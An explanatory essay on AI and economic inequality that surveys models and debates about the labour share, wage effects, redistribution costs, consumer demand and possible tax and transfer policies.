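People who warn about AI and inequality may be talking about different divisions. One is between labour and capital. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labour share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. Another is between workers whose tasks AI can do and workers whose tasks it can't. A third is between the people, firms and countries that can use the best models and those that can't. One gap can narrow while another widens. For example, a free chatbot that gave excellent legal advice would narrow the gap in access to advice, but it would also cut lawyers' pay and send income to whoever owned the computers.

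### A smaller share of a larger economy

Workers' total pay is GDP multiplied by the labour share. If GDP in 2030 without AI is set at 100, workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 132 and the labour share is 45 percent, so workers still receive about 60, while capital income rises to about 73. Total pay need not fall when the labour share does, but in this scenario owners take the whole gain.

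*How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, extends the arithmetic to ten years. Tabarrok asks how far the labour share can fall before workers as a group are worse off than they would be with 2 percent annual growth and no AI. If growth with AI is 5 percent, GDP ends up about 34 percent higher than without it, and the share can fall to 45 percent. If growth is 10 percent, the share can fall to 28 percent. The table shows three views of the next ten years and the transfer that would make up any shortfall.

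| View | Growth a year | Labour share after ten years | Share at which workers break even | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic economist, after Acemoglu | 2.1% | 56.6% | 59% | 2.7% of GDP |
| Optimistic economist | 4.1% | 51.4% | 49% | none |
| Technology optimist, after Amodei | 10% | 22.9% | 28% | 5.3% of GDP |

The last row surprised Tabarrok most. In that scenario, workers receive less than a quarter of national income, yet a transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP would restore what they lost. The arithmetic is right, but the scenario combines a very large fall in the labour share with very fast growth. If the share fell to 45 percent while growth rose only to 2.5 percent, AI would have added about 5 percent to GDP, and fully compensating workers would take 12 percent of GDP. Tabarrok agrees that redistribution becomes very difficult in such a case.

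In Korinek and colleagues' model, GDP rises by 7.2 percent if AI's reach and cost savings match the middle scenario but AI automates more of the work, it creates no new tasks, and the supply of capital is slow. Protecting the income of cognitive workers would take 84 percent of that gain.

In the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations as a group earn 31 percent less than they would without AI. Tabarrok's test still requires no transfer, because electricians and builders gain about as much as accountants and programmers lose. Fully compensating cognitive workers would cost about 9 percent of GDP, which is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined and more than a third of the extra capital income. Losses also vary among cognitive workers, since those who keep their jobs lose 11.5 percent and those who lose their jobs may earn nothing for months.

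Korinek and colleagues write that transfers of this size in response to technological change have no precedent. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), Tabarrok considers this too pessimistic, partly because occupations can shrink through retirement. If a career lasts 40 years, about 9 percent of accountants retire in three and a half years, and 25 percent in ten. The extreme scenario removes 21.5 percent of cognitive jobs by 2030. Retirement could absorb less than half of that fall in time, and Tabarrok concedes that it won't do much by then. Over ten years it could absorb nearly all of the fall, but only if firms hired hardly any beginners. The burden would then shift to young people, though they can choose another career more easily than a 50-year-old can change one.

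Tabarrok also points out that governments have made large payments before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain compensated slaveowners after abolition with a one-time payment of about 5 percent of GDP. Neither comes near 9 percent every year, and the slaveowners had political influence that displaced office workers may lack.

### How fast new capital arrives

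The split between wages and profits also depends on how easily the economy can add datacentres, chips and machines. In the middle scenario AI raises TFP by about 3 percent by 2030, and the whole gain ends up either in wages or in the price that firms pay to rent capital. Weighted by their shares of income, the two increases must add up to it:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the rental price of capital ≈ 0.032

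If investors supply all the capital that firms want at the old price, workers receive the entire gain and wages rise by about 5.5 percent. Korinek and colleagues instead assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its price. Firms then bid the price up by 4.6 percent, and wages rise by only 1.9 percent.

The next table shows how the results change as that response varies. Its figures differ slightly from the 1.9 and 5.5 percent above because they come from the full simulation, in which some displaced workers are still looking for jobs.

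| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its price | Average wage, middle scenario | Average wage, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3% (the paper's assumption) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| As much as firms want | +5.6% | +30.1% |

Shortages of chips or electricity would therefore hold down pay as well as growth. In the bottom right case, average pay rises by 30 percent even though the labour share falls to 49 percent.

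Automation lowers the average wage when it reduces costs only slightly and the supply of capital grows slowly. The income workers earned from the task then goes to the owners of capital, as in the law office example. If machines are scarce, their price rises by more than the cost saving, and wages fall to cover the difference. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies with such small savings "so-so" technologies.

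In the middle scenario, whether the average wage rises or falls depends on how much cheaper AI is than a person. With the rest of that scenario unchanged, including its assumed supply of capital, Korinek and colleagues' equations give a fall of about 2 percent if AI costs 90 percent as much as a person, like the £4,500 software in the hypothetical law office. They give a rise of about 15 percent if it costs 10 percent as much, like the £500 software. At the lower cost, the average wage would rise slightly even with no extra capital.

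Over decades, firms can build more machines, so the supply of capital is probably closer to fully elastic than to fixed. In standard models, workers receive all the productivity gains when capital supply is fully elastic, but those models assume that some work still requires people.

### Pay when computers can do any job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, AI with enough computing power can do every kind of work, including physical work with machines, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

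Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, so an economy that keeps growing needs ever more of it, or else the price of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts or literature. Restrepo suspects that academic economics is also supplementary.

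Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with a growing number of computers. People may keep some supplementary work, because replacing them would use up computing that earns more elsewhere. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

A × (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computing, H is the computing it would take to replicate everyone's work, and A is the output of one unit of computing. People and computers no longer need each other, so their contributions simply add up. A worker earns A times the computing needed to replicate the most demanding work that the worker can do.

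Suppose 1,000 people live in such an economy, one server can replicate one person, and a server produces £50,000 a year.

| Servers | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £100 million | £50 million | 50% |
| 9,000 | £500 million | £50 million | 10% |
| 99,000 | £5 billion | £50 million | 1% |

Everyone's pay stays at £50,000 while the labour share falls towards zero. Supplementary work does not change this. If a server could replace a tour guide, nobody would pay the guide more than £50,000, and guides would earn less if many people wanted the job.

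Better software does not necessarily lower pay in this economy. If engineers halve the computing that AI needs for every kind of work, each server produces twice as much but each person does the work of only half a server, so pay stays at £50,000. If they halve it for legal work alone, lawyers who can do no other work lose almost half their pay. Falling token prices therefore mainly threaten the pay of people whose work gets cheaper faster than other work does.

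Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before AI. If they did, a representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn their old pay. In a competitive economy, people would take that opportunity. The result applies to workers as a group, so some may still do badly.

Whether pay changes gradually or suddenly depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate each skill gradually and pay changes smoothly. If the limit is algorithms, pay can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that protected a profession. Cheap computing makes a sudden drop more likely.

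### Whether pay could fall below subsistence

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025, Matthew Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett starts from a standard production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here L is labour, K is capital, W is land or anything else in fixed supply, and the three exponents add up to one. AI that can do any job adds to L, so each extra worker has less capital and land to work with and adds less to output.

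Suppose the powers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If AI multiplies labour tenfold while capital stays the same, wages fall by 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, they fall by only 21 percent, and a 26 percent improvement in technology would cancel that fall. So the greater danger at first is a sudden increase in AI workers without more factories and railways. Barnett accepts that AI would also help to build factories and improve technology, and thinks wages could rise for many years.

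Long-run pessimism about wages rests on physical limits. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so progress must eventually stop, and scarce land and energy would then push wages down. This argument is convincing over 30,000 years but weak over the next hundred, unless AI makes the remaining progress very quickly. Scarce land would lower wages sooner if capital and labour were poor substitutes for it.

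Many economists argue that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Barnett answers that this guarantees them work but sets no minimum for what it pays. In a world without AI, wages cannot stay below subsistence because workers would die and labour would become scarce. AI workers need only electricity, so labour would stay plentiful even if wages fell below what people need to live.

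The two economists disagree about whether computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. The workers Restrepo describes can move to a zone without AI only if they can get land and power there. If datacentres outbid them for both, they cannot return to their old lives. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and land income combined would still rise. That is a good answer for a country that shares its land income equally, but elsewhere tenants who own no land could still be worse off.

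*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), a post on the blog of a start-up that works on automating jobs, argues that most people could become much better off while their wages collapse, because they would have income from investments and other sources. That outcome depends heavily on who owns what.

Trammell and Patel (2025) think full automation would probably make inequality among owners grow indefinitely. At present, returns fall as people save more, because tools need workers to use them. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so each extra hammer lowers the return on the others and raises the worker's pay. If machines needed no workers, returns would no longer fall in this way. If one family's wealth then grew by 7 percent a year and another's by 3 percent, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's would double about every 18 years.

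Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that accumulation can wipe out the labour share only if the return on capital always exceeds depreciation plus what savers demand for waiting, which Albrecht considers an extreme assumption. It would be extreme today, but it could hold indefinitely in Restrepo's economy, where the return never falls because each new server adds as much as the last. The disagreement therefore depends on whether automation will ever be complete.

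### Who will buy what AI makes

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a thought exercise by James van Geelen and Alap Shah that Citrini Research published in February 2026, is about Storm's Karl Marx question of who will buy what AI produces if workers lose their pay. In its scenario, AI agents replace well-paid office workers, who take gig work and push down pay there too. The displaced workers cut their spending and struggle with their mortgages, while software companies default on their loans. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, and American share prices fall 38 percent from their peak. Van Geelen and Shah use the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates.

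*The Economist* and others objected that the economics was wrong. The main problem is that GDP counts only what somebody buys or keeps in stock, so output that nobody wants cannot keep raising it. Every sale is also somebody's income, so if workers earn less, owners earn more, and demand collapses only if owners neither spend nor invest the money. In the extreme scenario, they invest so much that the capital stock is 56 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI.

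The story is more plausible over a year or two. A programmer who loses a job cuts spending at once, but new investment takes time to plan, and professionals owe a lot of mortgage debt. Together, these could cause a bad recession. Governments and central banks know how to fight recessions, though they may be slow to act.

In the longer run, pay also depends on what people want to buy. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move to a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them, such as teaching, therapy, childcare, hospitality and craft. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, because people spent most of their rising incomes on other things. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and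 the rest to changing prices. Rich households already spend disproportionately on dining out, entertainment and education.

Imas also offers evidence from an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44 percent if a person made it and by 21 percent if it was made with AI. People apparently regard anything made with AI as easy to reproduce. This is decent evidence about art, but a patient who prefers a human therapist at the same price might still choose a much better or cheaper AI. Imas claims only that the labour share will not reach zero, though it may well fall.

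Philip Trammell tests the idea in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a consumer's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can give up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services. But people tire of them as they become plentiful. If L stays at 1, human services take 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10. Even a mild taste for human services can therefore give workers nearly all the income.

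Trammell nevertheless thinks the labour share will probably approach zero in the long run. Natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented goods would stay scarce too, and people and governments would keep paying for cybersecurity, weapons and lawsuits, where each side needs to outspend the other. Time is also limited, so going to a concert means missing machine-made entertainment that may be far better. Some people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver.

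Trammell's objections are strongest for a future of enormous wealth and weaker for the next couple of decades, when most people will still want more material goods and may well pay more for human attention. But jobs in the relational sector might not pay well even in those decades, because displaced workers could crowd into them. Therapists' fees would fall, for example, if every displaced lawyer trained as a therapist.

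### Access to the best models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the companies that sell the best models cannot keep everybody else from using AI. The UK Government Office for Science expects those companies to stay ahead while slightly less advanced abilities become commodities. If so, most people will have good models but not the best ones.

A lag of a few months would hardly matter to the law office, because next quarter's contracts will be no harder than this quarter's. It would matter more in contests, such as a cyber-attack or a race to patent a drug, where one side can win because its model is slightly better.

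A free model still needs chips to run on. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, or one for every 50 to 250 people in the world. With efficient open models, the same memory could run billions. Large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon own much of the world's AI computing capacity and rent it out. Open-weight models can lower the price of access to a good model, but they do not reduce owners' income from scarce chips, which makes up nearly all income in Restrepo's economy.

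People in countries with few datacentres can use cheap AI services, but the profits go abroad, where their governments cannot easily tax them. Imas adds that the case for human services is strongest in rich countries, where people can afford them as incomes rise. Poorer countries have built their economies on producing commodities for rich ones, and AI may do much of that work more cheaply.

The division of gains also depends on market power. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which people build AI. Pay falls for workers replaced by AI, rises in line with GDP for those who are neither replaced by AI nor needed to build it, and rises faster than GDP for those needed to build it. A monopoly would charge more for AI, so firms would adopt it more slowly. The wage gap between builders and replaced workers would be smaller, but the economy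 would also produce less.

### What governments could do

In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu, signed an open letter about AI's effect on the economy. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), they urged policymakers to prioritise research and build guardrails. Economists have proposed more specific measures, each with its own assumptions.

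Tabarrok would move taxes from labour to consumption. American payroll taxes raise about 6 percent of GDP, and a consumption tax could replace them. If workers do 45 percent of the spending, each dollar moved saves them a dollar in payroll tax and costs them 45 cents in consumption tax. Moving 5 percent of GDP would therefore gain them 2.75 percent of GDP. Tabarrok assumes that labour's share of spending equals its share of income, which should hold only in the long run. Until then, rich owners save more, so workers do a larger share of the spending. If that share were 60 percent, workers would gain only 40 cents per dollar. Unemployed people pay no payroll tax, so they would need direct payments.

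Korinek and Lockwood (2026) also begin with consumption taxes, because labour taxes would raise less relative to GDP as the capital share rose. For capital, they distinguish normal returns, which are the minimum an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile, from rents, which are anything above that. Taxing rents does not reduce efficiency, while taxing normal returns discourages investment. The two are hard to tell apart, since a high profit may be a rent or a reward for an investment that most people expected to fail.

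Taxing computing would discourage investment, which would hurt workers too while they need capital to work with, as the wage figures for slow and fast capital show. In the long run of Restrepo's model, pay does not depend on the number of servers, so this objection to the tax is weaker. The tax would still slow the growth that finances any transfers.

Jackson and Kanik propose taxing the people who build AI, whose pay rises fastest, and giving the money to the workers AI replaces. As AI improves and makes everyone richer, the tax rate needed to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living first rises and then falls, while the rate needed to share the gains equally keeps rising. In their model, taxes don't change how much people work. This makes the proposal look more workable than it might be, because AI engineers could move abroad. They also find that a tax on a monopolist's profits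 could not fund full compensation at first, because early profits grow more slowly than workers' losses.

Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns. Under public ownership, payments would grow with the economy, but a government would have to buy or take the computing and then run it well. *An AI Capability Threshold for Funding a UBI* examines a basic income paid from AI profits. Raising the public share of those profits from about 15 to 33 percent, roughly the difference between American and Scandinavian practice, would halve the AI capability needed to fund it. This is essentially because a government that takes twice the share needs half the profits. The higher share helps only if companies do not move their profits elsewhere.

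A government also has to act before it knows how the gains will be divided. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) compares a case in which everyone gains proportionally with one in which only the richest fifth gains. A government could prepare for both with a transfer to workers that grows automatically as the labour share falls. For example, a transfer equal to half of any fall below 60 percent would cost 0.3 percent of GDP in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, 2 percent in the middle one and 7.4 percent in the extreme one. Statisticians measure the labour share with a delay and often revise it, so the payments would arrive late, and the government would still have to decide which workers should receive them.
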